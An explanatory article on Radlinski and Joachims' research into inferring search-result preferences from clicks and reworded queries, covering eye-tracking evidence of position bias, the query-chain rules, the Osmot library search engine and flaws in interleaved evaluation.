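# Query Chains and FairPairs: Filip Radlinski and Thorsten Joachims on inferring preferences from search clicks

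## What a click on a search result does and does not show

Query Chains and FairPairs are methods that use people's clicks to infer what they want from a search engine. Filip Radlinski and Thorsten Joachims developed both at Cornell University. *Query Chains* (2005) showed how a search engine can learn from the way people reword a failed search. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* (2006) introduced FairPairs, an algorithm that randomly swaps neighbouring results so that position on the page cannot explain the preferences it collects. Radlinski, then a doctoral student, is now a research scientist at Google in London, according to his Google Research page. Joachims is still at Cornell, where he is Vice Provost for AI Strategy, according to the news report *Cornell launches AI fellows initiative backed by $1.25 million donor gift* (2026).

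Both methods address a shortage of training data. A search engine is meant to rank documents by relevance, or how well each one answers the need behind the query. Programmers can tune the ranking by hand, but a ranking tuned for one collection often works badly on another, so researchers have turned to programs that learn from examples. In the evaluations run by the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), human assessors supply such examples by marking each of the top results from every competing system as relevant or not. These judgments are good, but Radlinski and Joachims consider them too expensive for most purposes, and they add that experts may judge relevance differently from an engine's users. Asking the users helps little, since few will stop to rate documents.

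Search engines can collect clicks at almost no cost. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) describes a simple way to record them. Each link on the results page points to an intermediate server, which records the query and the address and then forwards the person to the document. Researchers call this kind of evidence implicit feedback because it comes from people's behaviour rather than from ratings they were asked to give. Reading time and scrolling are other examples.

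A click on a search result can be interpreted as an absolute judgment that the document is relevant to the query, or more cautiously as a pairwise preference, meaning that one document is more relevant than another for that query. The absolute interpretation is more obvious, and some early systems used it, including a university search engine that added the words of a query to any document people clicked after typing it. The pairwise interpretation is a weaker claim, and most of the case for it rests on problems with the absolute one.

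The main problem is presentation bias, meaning that a result's position on the page influences whether people click it, apart from its relevance. Radlinski and Joachims give an example from a search engine they built for arXiv, the archive of academic papers. People clicked the fifth result for only about 5 per cent of queries. When the researchers moved the fiftieth result to first or second place, people clicked it more often than that. This doesn't show that the fiftieth result was more relevant than the fifth.

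### What the students looked at

A server log records what people clicked but not what they saw before clicking, which makes the clicks hard to interpret. Joachims and several colleagues therefore tracked people's eyes while they searched. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), by Joachims, Granka and colleagues, gives the fullest account. In the first phase, the researchers recruited 34 Cornell undergraduates and obtained usable eye data from 29. In the second, they recruited 22 more students and obtained usable data from 16. An early poster by Granka, Joachims and Gay, *Eye-Tracking Analysis of User Behavior in WWW Search*, and the Query Chains paper both put the first group at 36, but the poster's counts of men and women add up to 34.

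Every student answered the same ten questions, starting each time from Google. Five asked for a particular page, such as the Greyhound bus route map or the homepage of Michael Jordan (the statistician). The other five asked for a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) reports that an experimenter read each question aloud and the students typed whatever queries they liked. The students knew the study was about how people search the web, but not that the researchers were specifically interested in the results page. Software between the browser and Google removed the advertisements and logged every click.

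For each result, Google displayed what the researchers call an abstract: the title, a snippet of text, the address and some further details. Searchers have to decide whether to click based on the abstract alone. The researchers counted an abstract as viewed if the student's gaze paused on it at least once for roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds.

Students looked at the first and second abstracts almost equally often, but their first click was on the first result far more often than on the second. They usually looked at both abstracts within the first two or three pauses of the eye, and looked at the third some time later. Only five or six results fitted on the screen without scrolling. The results below those got less attention, but it was spread more evenly, which suggests that rank mattered less once a student had scrolled.

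On average, the students read the results from top to bottom. Before clicking the third result, they had looked at the second in 82.6 per cent of cases and at the first in 73.9 per cent. They seldom looked far below the result they clicked, but they looked at the abstract immediately below it about half the time. In the poster's data, students took 7.78 seconds on average to pick a document.

### Swapping the top two results

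The quality of the results could explain the gap between looking and clicking. Google usually puts the better result first, and perhaps the students read both abstracts and chose the better one. If so, position itself would not have influenced their clicks.

The researchers designed the second phase to separate the two. They assigned each student to one of three conditions. Some saw Google's results in the normal order, some saw them with the top two swapped, and some saw the whole page reversed, so that Google's tenth result came first. The 16 students with usable eye data split six, five and five. When asked afterwards, none said they had suspected anything. Five judges who had not been searchers then ranked the abstracts by how promising each looked for answering the question. They saw the abstracts in random order, so Google's ranking could not sway them.

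Joachims and colleagues then counted clicks on the top two results, grouped by which one the judges thought more relevant. The counts below leave out ties, and a student who clicked both results is counted in both of the last two columns.

| Order shown | More relevant result | Cases | Clicks on top result | Clicks on lower result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Top | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Normal | Lower | 20 | 7 | 4 |
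| Swapped | Top | 28 | 16 | 2 |
| Swapped | Lower | 36 | 12 | 9 |

People tend to cite the last row, where students clicked the top result more often than the lower one, 12 times against 9, even when the lower result was better. Radlinski and Joachims write in their 2006 paper that users "still clicked predominantly on the top ranked result", which is strong wording for a difference of three clicks.

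The better evidence comes from comparing the last two rows. When students clicked exactly one of the two results, they chose the better one 15 times out of 16 if it was on top, but only 7 times out of 17 if it was underneath. If relevance alone determined the choice, those fractions should be about the same. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a probability of 0.003 for a gap this large arising by chance. The normal condition yields the same probability, but I would not put much weight on the exact figure.

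 A handful of students produced all of these cases, and the test treats every case as independent of the others.

The same table shows that clicks reflect relevance as well as position. In the swapped condition, the lower result got 9 clicks in 36 cases when it was the better of the two, and 2 clicks in 28 cases when it was the worse.

Joachims and colleagues use the term "trust bias" for people's tendency to click highly ranked links more often, even when they have seen a more relevant abstract elsewhere on the page, because they trust the engine's ranking. In 2005 they presented the role of trust as a conclusion, but by 2007 they called it a conjecture, which seems right. The eye-tracking data from the first phase could also be explained by students often not comparing results. When students clicked the first result, they had looked at the second beforehand in only 56.8 per cent of cases,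 though the true share is probably a little higher because the eye-tracker missed some glances. Trust and haste would both bias clicks towards highly ranked results, so they create the same problem for anyone trying to learn from clicks.

The size of the effect may have changed since. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the three conditions in April 2016 with 25 students in Germany, and reported the results in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. They were replicating Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues' *In Google we trust*, a companion article by much of the Cornell group, which had found that students were strongly biased towards higher links. In the German experiment, position still had a significant effect on clicks, but relevance had a much larger one. The result Google ranked first received about 80 per cent of clicks when it was in first place and about 55 per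 cent when the researchers moved it to second.

This finding conflicts with the Cornell result, but differences between the two experiments could explain why. Most of the German students were taking courses related to library and information studies, and may have known more than most people about web searching. They also rated the relevance of the results themselves, after searching. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this better than using outside judges, but a student might rate a result higher because they had just clicked it.

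### The company a result keeps

A second problem is that students clicked on worse results, on average, when the order was reversed. They partly adapted by looking further down the page, and the average position of the results they clicked moved down from 2.66 to 4.03. But this did not fully make up for the worse ranking. Joachims and colleagues scored each clicked abstract by its place in the judges' ordering, where 1 is the best on the page. The average was 2.10 in the normal condition and 2.45 in the reversed one, a modest but statistically significant drop in quality.

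Whether someone clicks a result depends partly on how good the surrounding results are, so people tend to click less relevant documents on a poor page of results than on a good one. This is called quality-of-context bias.

In 2002, Joachims had pointed to a related puzzle in data from LASER, a search engine for the web pages of Carnegie Mellon's computer science school. LASER had run three ranking methods, and people who judged the rankings found that they differed substantially in quality. But the average position of the clicked results was almost the same for all three (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04, over roughly 1,400 queries). Users apparently clicked whatever looked most promising among the results they had scanned, even if it wasn't a good result.

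To treat a click as an absolute judgment of relevance, one would have to correct it for how much the person trusted the search engine and how good the engine was. Neither is easy to measure, and the clicks were supposed to be a way of measuring the engine's quality.

### Reading a click against the results above it

The rule Joachims proposed in 2002 avoids making the correction. His example is a person who searches for "support vector machine" and clicks the first, third and seventh results. The clicks don't prove that any of the three is relevant. But if the person read down the page, they saw the second result and passed it over before clicking the third, so the third is probably more relevant than the second. By the same reasoning, the seventh is probably more relevant than the second, fourth, fifth and sixth, which makes five pairwise preferences from three clicks.

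Let *C* be the set of positions that the person clicked. For every position *i* in *C*, the rule is to record that result *i* is more relevant than each skipped result *j*, where *j* is a position above *i* that is not in *C*.

The idea has a precedent in the economic theory of revealed preference, which infers how much a buyer values goods, something nobody can observe, from what the buyer chooses among the available options. Joachims and colleagues make this comparison explicitly, and it helps to explain why the relative reading copes better with the two biases. Trust bias pushes people towards the higher result, but the rule records a preference only when someone clicks the lower one instead, so the bias cannot have produced that preference. Quality-of-context bias changes what a click indicates about a document's absolute relevance, but the rule compares only documents on the same page,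 so a bad page affects both documents in a pair equally. When the group checked the rule against human judges, its preferences matched theirs about four times in five.

The rule assumes that people saw the results they skipped, and the eye-tracking data support this better for results near the click than for those far above it. Before clicking the fifth result, students had looked at the third in 81.8 per cent of cases but at the first in only 54.5 per cent. Some of the preferences inferred from a low click therefore involve results that the person never looked at.

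A more awkward limitation is that every preference favours a lower result over a higher one. Radlinski and Joachims observe that an engine could satisfy all of these preferences by reversing its ranking, which makes them difficult to use as training data. They addressed this by swapping results at random. The rule also infers nothing from a page on which the person clicked only the first result or no result. Such pages were common in the Cornell study. In the first phase, students averaged 0.9 clicks per query and 1.9 queries per question, and they could type another query when the results disappointed them.

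## The laboratory test: preferences from reworded queries against human judges

When a search engine returns nothing useful, comparing a click with the results above it provides very little information. Radlinski and Joachims give the example of someone who searched Cornell's library page for "NDLF", looking for the website of the National Digital Library Foundation. The engine returned only notes of meetings that mentioned people who worked there. The website was missing, probably because the page did not contain the abbreviation. A click could therefore indicate only which set of notes this person preferred.

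A student in the eye-tracking study had similar trouble with Google when looking for the name of the house that Ezra Cornell, the university's founder, built for himself. None of the top ten results was relevant, and the student was unlikely to reach any relevant page further down.

Both people went on to type other queries. Later queries are often more successful, and a click on one of their results is also evidence about the query that failed. Joachims and colleagues give the example of someone who types "oed", clicks nothing, then types "oxford english dictionary" and clicks a result. This person would presumably have liked to see that result the first time. The page need not contain the string "oed", and the engine may not have returned it for "oed" at all, in which case clicks on the first results page could not have revealed the connection.

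Radlinski and Joachims use the term "query chain" for a sequence of queries by one person pursuing the same information need. Chains were common in the second phase of the Cornell study, where students typed 2.2 queries per question on average. The students clicked nothing for about 40 per cent of their queries.

### Six rules for reading a chain

Radlinski and Joachims use six rules to turn a query chain into pairwise preferences. Each preference applies to a particular query, because which of two documents is better can depend on the query.

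| Rule | Preference recorded | Query it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Click over skipped above | A clicked result over each skipped result above it | The query that returned both |
| First over second | The first result over the second, if the person clicked only the first of the two | The query that returned both |
| Click over skipped above, carried back | The same pairs as "click over skipped above" | An earlier query in the chain |
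| First over second, carried back | The same pair as "first over second" | An earlier query in the chain |
| Click over skipped in an earlier query | A clicked result over the results the person skipped in an earlier query, and over the one just below their last click there | The earlier query |
| Click over top two of an earlier query | A clicked result over the first two results of an earlier query that received no clicks | The earlier query |

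The first two rules need only a single query, and the first is the one Joachims proposed in 2002. The two "carried back" rules assume that the person wanted the same thing throughout the chain, and so would have made the same choice if the engine had shown the later results for the earlier query.

The last two rules compare results from different pages and rely on what the eye-tracking study found about where people look. The rule for skipped results therefore includes the result just below the last click. For the top-two rule, Radlinski and Joachims assume that someone who clicked nothing saw and rejected at least the first two results. They record these preferences only for the earlier query because they assume the later query's ranking already satisfies them.

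Suppose that query 1 returns *a*, *b* and *c*, and the person clicks nothing. They reword it as query 2, which returns *x*, *y* and *z*, and they click *y*. Writing *y* >₁ *a* for "*y* is more relevant than *a* for query 1", the rules give four preferences:

- *y* >₂ *x*, because the person skipped *x* and clicked *y* below it
- *y* >₁ *x*, which is the same preference carried back to query 1
- *y* >₁ *a* and *y* >₁ *b*, because query 1 received no clicks and these were its top two results

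No preference involves *c* or *z*, since the person may not have looked at either. Without the chain, the log would yield only *y* >₂ *x* and no preference for query 1.

If the person had clicked *a* before rewording query 1, the rules would still give *y* >₁ *x*, and they would add *a* >₁ *b*, because the person clicked the first result and not the second. They would also give *y* >₁ *b*, because *b* is just below the last click. They would give no preference between *y* and *a*, since the person clicked both.

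### Asking the judges

To check the rules, the researchers used the searches of the 16 students from the second phase. Their software had saved every results page and the pages it linked to. Five judges took all the results that a student had come across while working on a question and ranked them by relevance to that question, with ties allowed. They read the saved pages in random order, without Google's abstracts. A rule's accuracy is the percentage of its preferences that agree with the judge's, leaving out ties.

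| Source of the preference | Agreement with judges (%) |
|---|---|
| Click over skipped above | 78.2 ± 5.6 |
| First over second | 63.4 ± 16.5 |
| Click over skipped in an earlier query | 68.0 ± 8.4 |
| Click over top two of an earlier query, which had no clicks | 84.5 ± 6.1 |
| The same comparison when the earlier query did have a click | 67.7 ± 9.4 |
| One judge compared with another | 86.4 |

The margins are 95 per cent confidence intervals. They are probably too narrow because they, like Fisher's exact test on the swapped results, were calculated as if every observation were independent. Joachims and colleagues say this assumption should be taken with "a grain of salt".

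The top-two rule did best, coming within two percentage points of the judges' agreement with each other. It applies only when the earlier query got no clicks, while the rule for skipped results needs a click. To find out whether this explained why the top-two rule did so much better, Radlinski and Joachims tried its comparison on chains where the earlier query did have a click, leaving out the clicked results. Accuracy fell to 67.7 per cent, almost the same as for skipped results. They conclude that clicking nothing and then finding something with another query is particularly strong evidence about the earlier results. That seems right, because a person who clicks nothing has turned down every result they saw, while a person who clicks one may have passed over others that were nearly as good.

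The accuracy of the "first over second" rule has such a wide margin of error that it could be no better than guessing. An engine can also learn little from the rule, because it only confirms the existing order.

Radlinski and Joachims treat the judges' agreement with each other as an upper bound on how accurate any rule could be. The bound is rough, because when judges ordered the same students' results by their abstracts instead of the full pages, they agreed with each other 82.5 per cent of the time, while the top-two rule's preferences matched theirs 84.2 per cent of the time. The rule's pairs are probably easier, since it compares a result that somebody chose with results from a page they gave up on, while the judges' figure also covers close calls.

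A bigger limitation is that the judges assessed relevance to the question, regardless of which query the student had typed. Their verdict on a pair of pages is the same whichever query the preference belongs to, so the "carried back" rules have no accuracy figures of their own. For the same reason, the test could not check whether a preference holds for the earlier query when someone else types it.

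For example, suppose a student answering the question about Michael Jordan, the statistician, typed only the name, saw pages about the basketball player, clicked nothing, and then found the statistician's homepage by adding "statistician". The top-two rule would imply that the homepage is more relevant than the basketball pages for the query "Michael Jordan". The judges would agree because the question was about the statistician, but most people who type that name would not.

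The researchers also knew which queries belonged together, because they had set the questions. A working search engine has to guess.

### When the results were reversed

The figures from 2005 pool all 16 students, although they did not all see Google's results in the same order. In 2007, Joachims and colleagues separated the normal, swapped and reversed groups. The table below gives agreement with the judges who ordered the abstracts. The last row, which uses no clicks, shows how often Google's top result for a later query was more relevant than its top result for an earlier query in the same chain.

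| Preference | Normal (%) | Swapped (%) | Reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click over skipped in an earlier query | 84.5 ± 16.4 | 71.1 ± 17.0 | 54.6 ± 18.1 |
| Click over top two of an earlier query without clicks | 88.9 ± 12.9 | 80.0 ± 10.1 | 86.8 ± 12.1 |
| Later top result over earlier top result | 65.3 ± 15.2 | 68.2 ± 12.7 | 75.6 ± 15.1 |

The rule for skipped results worked well in the normal order, but in the reversed order it was no better than chance. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.007), though each group had only five or six students. The top-two rule worked in all three groups.

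Joachims and colleagues suggest that memory is the reason. When a student chose a result on the later page, the earlier results were no longer on the screen, and people generally make worse comparisons from memory. This fits the success of the top-two rule, which doesn't need a careful comparison between pages because the student had already rejected the earlier page. But students in the normal group also had to rely on memory, and the rule for skipped results still reached 84.5 per cent for them. Memory could therefore explain the drop only in combination with some effect of the order of the results, and the study did not test what that effect might be.

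They also compared a clicked result from a later query with a clicked result from an earlier one, which none of the six rules does. The judges preferred the later result's abstract only 50.6 per cent of the time, but its page 65.8 per cent of the time. A promising abstract can lead to a disappointing page, and the student then searches again.

The 2007 article defines the rule for skipped results without the extra result below the last click. It still reports the same 68.0 per cent agreement with the page judgments, so it is unclear which version of the rule that figure describes.

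### How much is due to better queries

Both papers compare the rules with a baseline of 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing. This is a demanding standard for "click over skipped above" in the normal order, because the rule always contradicts Google's ranking. That ranking is right more often than not, so random clicks would score below 50 per cent.

For the rules that compare results from different queries, 50 per cent is probably too low a baseline. Over all three groups, Google's top result for the later query was more relevant than its top result for the earlier query in 69.4 per cent of pairs. Joachims and colleagues take this to mean that students learned to write better queries as they searched. Given this difference, a rule could score well above 50 per cent by favouring later results, even if the clicks carried no information.

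Joachims and colleagues do not draw this inference about the chain rules, but they give a similar warning about a different rule, which prefers a clicked result to an unclicked one immediately below it. That rule would be right 62.4 per cent of the time even if users always clicked the first result blindly, because Google usually puts the better result first. They therefore call the rule's high accuracy when results appear in their normal order "somewhat misleading". The same warning applies to "first over second", whose 63.4 per cent accuracy is about what blind clicking would produce.

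The rule for skipped results had no overall advantage over the baseline of 69.4 per cent, which did not use clicks. It did much better than the baseline when results were in the normal order and much worse when the order was reversed. The top-two rule was still about 15 points above the baseline.

That lead may be overstated, because the 69.4 per cent covers every pair of queries in a chain, including those where the later query received no click. People are more likely to click when the results are good, so if the comparison included only later queries with a click, judges would probably prefer the later top result more often. Neither paper reports a fairer baseline, which would take exactly the chains that the top-two rule uses and replace the clicked result with an unclicked one from the same page.

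The 67.7 per cent variant also compares a clicked result from a later query with the top two results of an earlier one, so it benefits from better queries in much the same way. Yet it scored 17 points lower than the top-two rule, so the absence of a click on the earlier page seems to be informative in itself. It is less certain how much the click on the later page adds.

A search engine can still learn from a preference if the later result really is more relevant, whether the preference's accuracy comes from the click or from the new wording.

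### Rewording a request to a chat assistant

People also rephrase their requests when a chat assistant gives a poor answer. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested something close to the query-chain inference. They used a language model to search two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, for messages in which users seemed unhappy with an answer. In these messages, users rephrased the request, pointed out a mistake, supplied a correction or asked for missing information. For 1,000 such exchanges from each collection, the researchers compared the answers before and after the message, scoring them with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer.

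When given both of the user's messages, the reward model scored the second answer higher 58 per cent of the time in the LMSYS conversations and 74 per cent in WildChat. When given only the original request, it did so just 25 per cent of the time in LMSYS. The 25 per cent figure is the closest match to a query chain, where the issue is whether the later result is better for the earlier query. But a web page stays the same whichever query leads to it, while a chat assistant writes its second answer to fit the second message, so the answer may make little sense without it.

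The study is weak evidence about rephrasing in particular, because it pools rephrasing with the other three kinds of complaint. The language model also detected feedback unreliably. In conversations the researchers had fully labelled by hand, only 61.1 per cent of the messages it flagged were feedback.

The scoring is also disputed, because automated judges may undervalue feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise 1,000 real answers with and without seeing the user's complaint. Seeing it raised the share of revisions that dealt with the problem from 70 to 89 per cent for a larger model, and from 26 to 53 per cent for a smaller one. Where only the revision made with the complaint succeeded, a language model judge chose it in 34 per cent of cases for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller.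 However, a language model also decided which revisions had succeeded, and on real conversations its decisions agreed only weakly with human annotators' (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also faced the Michael Jordan problem. Before the experiment, they used a model to filter out complaints that reflected one person's wishes, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The model classified only 47.9 per cent of the complaints as ones where the requested change would suit everyone who asked the same question.

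## The working search engine: learning from query chains at Cornell's library

The laboratory study tested whether the inferred preferences were accurate, but not whether a search engine could use them to improve its ranking. To find out, Radlinski and Joachims built a search engine called Osmot, after "osmosis", for the Cornell University library website, which had more than 13,500 pages. Osmot ran on top of Nutch, an existing search engine that scores pages mainly by how well their words match the query. Osmot recorded what people typed and clicked, learned from the logs and reordered Nutch's results.

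### Finding the chains

The researchers manually grouped 1,285 queries from five weeks of logs into chains of related queries, first working separately and then together. Some connections were hard to spot, such as a search for a person followed by one for the department where that person taught.

They then listed every pair of queries that came from the same internet address within half an hour. There were 3,418 pairs, and in 3,096 of them both queries belonged to the same chain. A classifier trained on 16 features of each pair, including shared words, overlapping results and the time between the queries, was right 94.3 per cent of the time. Radlinski and Joachims report that assuming every pair belonged together was right 91.6 per cent of the time, although their counts give 90.6. They decided that the classifier's small advantage didn't justify the extra computation, and used the half-hour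 rule.

Both percentages weight long chains heavily. A chain of ten queries produces 45 pairs, while someone who types two unrelated queries produces only one, so the rule may be wrong for more than 9 per cent of visits. It would probably do worse on a general search engine, where people look up unrelated things in quick succession.

### The scoring function

Osmot learns with a ranking SVM, a support vector machine that learns a scoring function from pairwise preferences. Joachims had introduced the method in 2002. The function describes how well a document *d* matches a query *q* with a list of numbers called features, written Φ(*d*, *q*). It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

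score(*d*, *q*) = *w* · Φ(*d*, *q*)

The engine lists documents from the highest score to the lowest, so learning a ranking means choosing the weights *w*. Each preference puts a constraint on them. If document *a* is more relevant than document *b* for query *q*, the constraint is:

*w* · Φ(*a*, *q*) ≥ *w* · Φ(*b*, *q*) + 1 − ξ

The 1 is a margin, which makes *a* beat *b* by a clear amount. Some preferences are wrong or contradict each other, so every constraint has its own slack ξ, a number that cannot be negative and that measures how far the weights fall short. The SVM chooses the weights that minimise:

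½ *w* · *w* + *C* Σ ξ

The first term keeps the weights small, the second penalises violated preferences, and the constant *C* sets the balance between them. A weight therefore becomes large only if enough preferences support it.

Osmot uses two kinds of features. The 28 rank features describe where Nutch placed the document, with one for each of the first ten places and one for every fifth place from 15 to 100. Each equals 1 if the document is at that place or higher, and 0 otherwise. A document in fourth place has 0 for the first three features and 1 for the other 25.

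Each of the other features pairs one word with one document, and equals 1 when the query contains that word and that document is being scored. If people who type "oed" keep ending up on the library's page of dictionaries, the weight for that pair rises. The page then scores higher for "oed" even if "oed" doesn't appear on it. Most earlier systems that learned from clicks could only reorder or combine results that existing rankings had found.

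With these features, Osmot memorises individual cases, so what it learns about one word doesn't help with any other. This suited the library because its visitors' queries were repetitive. Thirty-eight per cent of queries contained at least one of the 100 most common words, excluding words like "of" and "the". The remaining queries gave Osmot much less to learn from.

### The reversal problem

Reversing Nutch's ranking would satisfy every preference for a clicked result over the skipped results above it. It would also satisfy most preferences from the rules that compare results across a chain, because the preferred page tends to be far down the earlier query's results or missing from them. The SVM could reverse the ranking by giving every rank feature a negative weight.

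Radlinski and Joachims prevented this by requiring each rank weight to be at least a fixed positive number. They set this minimum to 1, which guarantees the following scores from the rank features alone:

| Place in Nutch's ranking | Rank features equal to 1 | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 28 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 |
| 10 | 19 | 19 |
| 11 to 15 | 18 | 18 |
| 96 to 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Below 100, or not returned | 0 | 0 |

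A page that Nutch did not return needs an advantage of at least 28 in its word weights to overtake Nutch's top result. That advantage can come from raising the new page's weight, lowering the top result's weight, or both. A page in tenth place can move to first with an advantage of as little as 9.

The minimum stops the reversal, but the preferences are still biased. Nearly all of them push the rank weights down, so most of the weights probably ended up at or near the minimum. If so, the researchers' choice of minimum largely determined how much Osmot relied on Nutch's ranking, and the clicks had little effect. The right value isn't obvious. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback*, Radlinski and Joachims (2005) tested Osmot on simulated searchers with the minimum set to 0.01, which lowers the 28-point barrier to 0.28. They did not report how results changed with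 the setting in either study. Their 2006 method addresses the source of the bias by randomly swapping neighbouring results.

### What Osmot learned

Between June and December 2004, Osmot recorded 9,949 queries and 7,429 clicks while visitors saw Nutch's original ranking. The six rules turned these into 120,134 preferences. The rules that use one query at a time produced 45,610 of them, so adding the query-chain rules gave the SVM more than two and a half times as many preferences from the same logs.

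The largest positive weight, 22.8, connected the word "lexus" with the library's page for Lexis-Nexis, a database of legal and news documents. Visitors had been misspelling the name. Nutch returned no results for "lexus", so the page had nothing to outrank, and after training it came first for that search.

Four of the five most negative weights were for the word "ndlf" paired with the meeting notes that had frustrated the person looking for the National Digital Library Foundation. The note from March 1997, which had been the top result, received a weight of −21.0. With the rank weights at their minimum, this would cut its score from 28 to 7, low enough for other pages to pass it easily. After training, a search for "ndlf" gave similar results to a search for the foundation's full name, which Radlinski and Joachims judged slightly more useful. They also discovered that the engine had never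 indexed the foundation's main page, so Osmot could not show it to users.

Some associations made less sense. The word "and" was associated with a page titled "Printable News and Notes 07/03", with a weight of 19.6. Radlinski and Joachims say this association is of little practical interest, but about 2.5 per cent of queries contained "and". If the rank weights were at their minimum, a weight of 19.6 would lift the page above Nutch's tenth result for any of those queries, unless the weights of other words changed the order.

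### The test on the library's visitors

Osmot compared rankings by interleaving, which merges two rankings into one list and uses clicks to tell which ranking searchers prefer. A coin toss decides which ranking goes first. The rankings then take turns adding their next result to the list, and a ranking loses its turn if that result is already there. On average, a searcher reading down the list sees the same number of results from each ranking.

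Osmot treats the lowest click as the point where the person stopped reading. It works out how many results from each ranking were needed to build the list down to that point, and counts the clicks on those results. The ranking with more clicks wins the query.

The test ran from 10 December 2004 to 18 February 2005. Osmot randomly assigned each visitor to one of two comparisons. In one, it merged the ranking learned from chains with Nutch's original ranking; in the other, with a ranking learned from the same logs using only the single-query rules.

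| Comparison | Chains won | Other ranking won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains against the original ranking | 392 | 239 | 579 |
| Chains against learning without chains | 211 | 160 | 855 |

Excluding ties, the ranking learned from chains won 62 per cent of queries against the original and 57 per cent against the ranking learned without chains. Radlinski and Joachims report both leads as significant with over 99 per cent confidence, but the evidence for the lead over the original is much stronger. Their test treats each query as independent, though one visitor could contribute several related queries. The lead over learning without chains would lose significance at the usual 5 per cent level if its 371 untied queries were equivalent to only about 200 independent ones. The lead over the original would lose significance only if its 631 untied queries were equivalent to fewer than 70.

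The share of ties is a poor measure of how often the two rankings were equally good. Some ties came from queries where both rankings gave the same results, but a query with no clicks also counted as a tie. In the training logs, there were 2,520 fewer clicks than queries, so at least a quarter of queries must have had no clicks.

No judges checked the library's results for relevance. The researchers trained Osmot on clicks and then tested it on clicks, so a page with a misleadingly attractive abstract could benefit in both training and testing. They also never directly compared the ranking learned without chains with the original ranking, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from ordinary clicks.

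### A flaw in the interleaving

Giving the two rankings equal exposure doesn't guarantee that they get equal credit for clicks. Suppose the original ranking is *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, and the learned ranking puts a new page *x* on top, giving *x*, *a*, *b*, *c*. The table shows the first four results of the merged list for each outcome of the coin toss and, for each result, which ranking wins if the searcher clicks only that one.

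| Place | Original goes first | Winner if clicked | Learned goes first | Winner if clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | Original | *x* | Learned |
| 2 | *x* | Learned | *a* | Original |
| 3 | *b* | Original | *b* | Original |
| 4 | *c* | Original | *c* | Original |

Someone who clicks one of the four results at random should favour neither ranking, but the original wins three times out of four. The learned ranking inserted *x* and moved every other page down one place, so a click on any of those pages counts for the original. Among searchers who click once, the learned ranking wins only if *x* gets more clicks than *a*, *b* and *c* combined, so it could lose even if *x* were the most popular page of the four.

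This happens in practice. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* (Bi, Castells and colleagues, 2022) reports that the same merging method led to the wrong conclusion in three of ten experiments, which measured purchases instead of clicks. Bi and colleagues kept the method because it is simple, and corrected the credit afterwards. They divided each ranking's credit by the share of results that could have earned it credit. In the example, this means dividing the original's clicks by three quarters and the learned ranking's by one quarter, so that random clicks balance out.

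The flaw could have pushed the 2005 result in either direction. It made the learned ranking's lead look too small when Osmot promoted a page, as in the example, and too large when Osmot demoted one. If the learned ranking moves *a* from first place to last, *b*, *c* and *d* each move up, and random clicks favour the learned ranking by three to one. If a new page takes the place of a demoted one, no other page moves and the two effects cancel.

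Osmot did both, and Radlinski and Joachims do not report how often it did each. Chains are especially good at finding pages that the original query missed, so the flaw may have worked mostly against them. But the heavy penalties on the "ndlf" notes show that demotion mattered too. Demotions combined with mostly random clicks could in principle produce a lead as large as 62 per cent, but this seems unlikely because the laboratory study found that people's clicks respond to relevance. The imbalance in the example also comes entirely from the third and fourth places, and people click mostly near the top.

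Searches like "lexus" gave the learned ranking another advantage. If Nutch returned nothing, every result on the page came from the learned ranking, so any click counted in its favour, whether or not the clicked result was relevant.

Later methods avoid this flaw but have others. Team-draft interleaving tosses a coin at every turn and credits each click to the ranking that supplied the result, but Bi and colleagues note that it can miss differences between certain rankings. *Taking the Counterfactual Online* (2020) proves that each of three interleaving methods can be expected to pick the wrong ranking in some circumstances. Companies still use interleaving because it needs far less data than showing each ranking to a separate group of people. At Amazon, it was about 60 times as sensitive. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang,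 Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes its use at Airbnb.

### Click spam and ambiguous words

Radlinski and Joachims left open how well Osmot would cope with noisy clicks, words with two meanings, and click spam (clicks meant to manipulate the ranking). Their simulation covered noise and ambiguity. Simulated searchers typed queries, judged each abstract with some error, clicked, and sometimes tried another query. Osmot learned from 4,000 of them, re-ranked the results, and repeated the process.

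The rankings improved at every noise level, though less as noise increased. They improved even at the highest level, where the simulated searchers effectively ignored the abstracts and 48 per cent of the inferred preferences were wrong. Radlinski and Joachims explain that the searchers stopped once they clicked a completely relevant page, which left a weak signal in the data. They acknowledge that this may partly be an artefact of their set-up.

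To test the effect of ambiguity, they varied how many topics each word belonged to. Osmot learned faster when every word had a single topic, but still did well when words belonged to three topics on average. They measured success by the relevance of the best page in the top five, averaged over all searchers. This average can rise even if results get worse for people who want the rarer meaning of a word, such as someone looking for Michael Jordan the statistician. At the library, anyone searching for the car brand Lexus would have got a legal database.

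The simulation did not include click spam, and success with random noise is weak evidence that Osmot would resist it, because random errors partly cancel out while a spammer's clicks all favor the same page. The half-hour rule also makes an attack fairly simple. A spammer could search for a popular word, click nothing, then search for their own page and click it. Osmot would treat the two queries as a chain, even if they were unrelated, and record a preference for the page over the top two results for the popular word. A single visit would have little effect, since large weights need many preferences, but a program could repeat the visit thousands of times.

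## The proof and the field experiment: swapping neighbouring results at random

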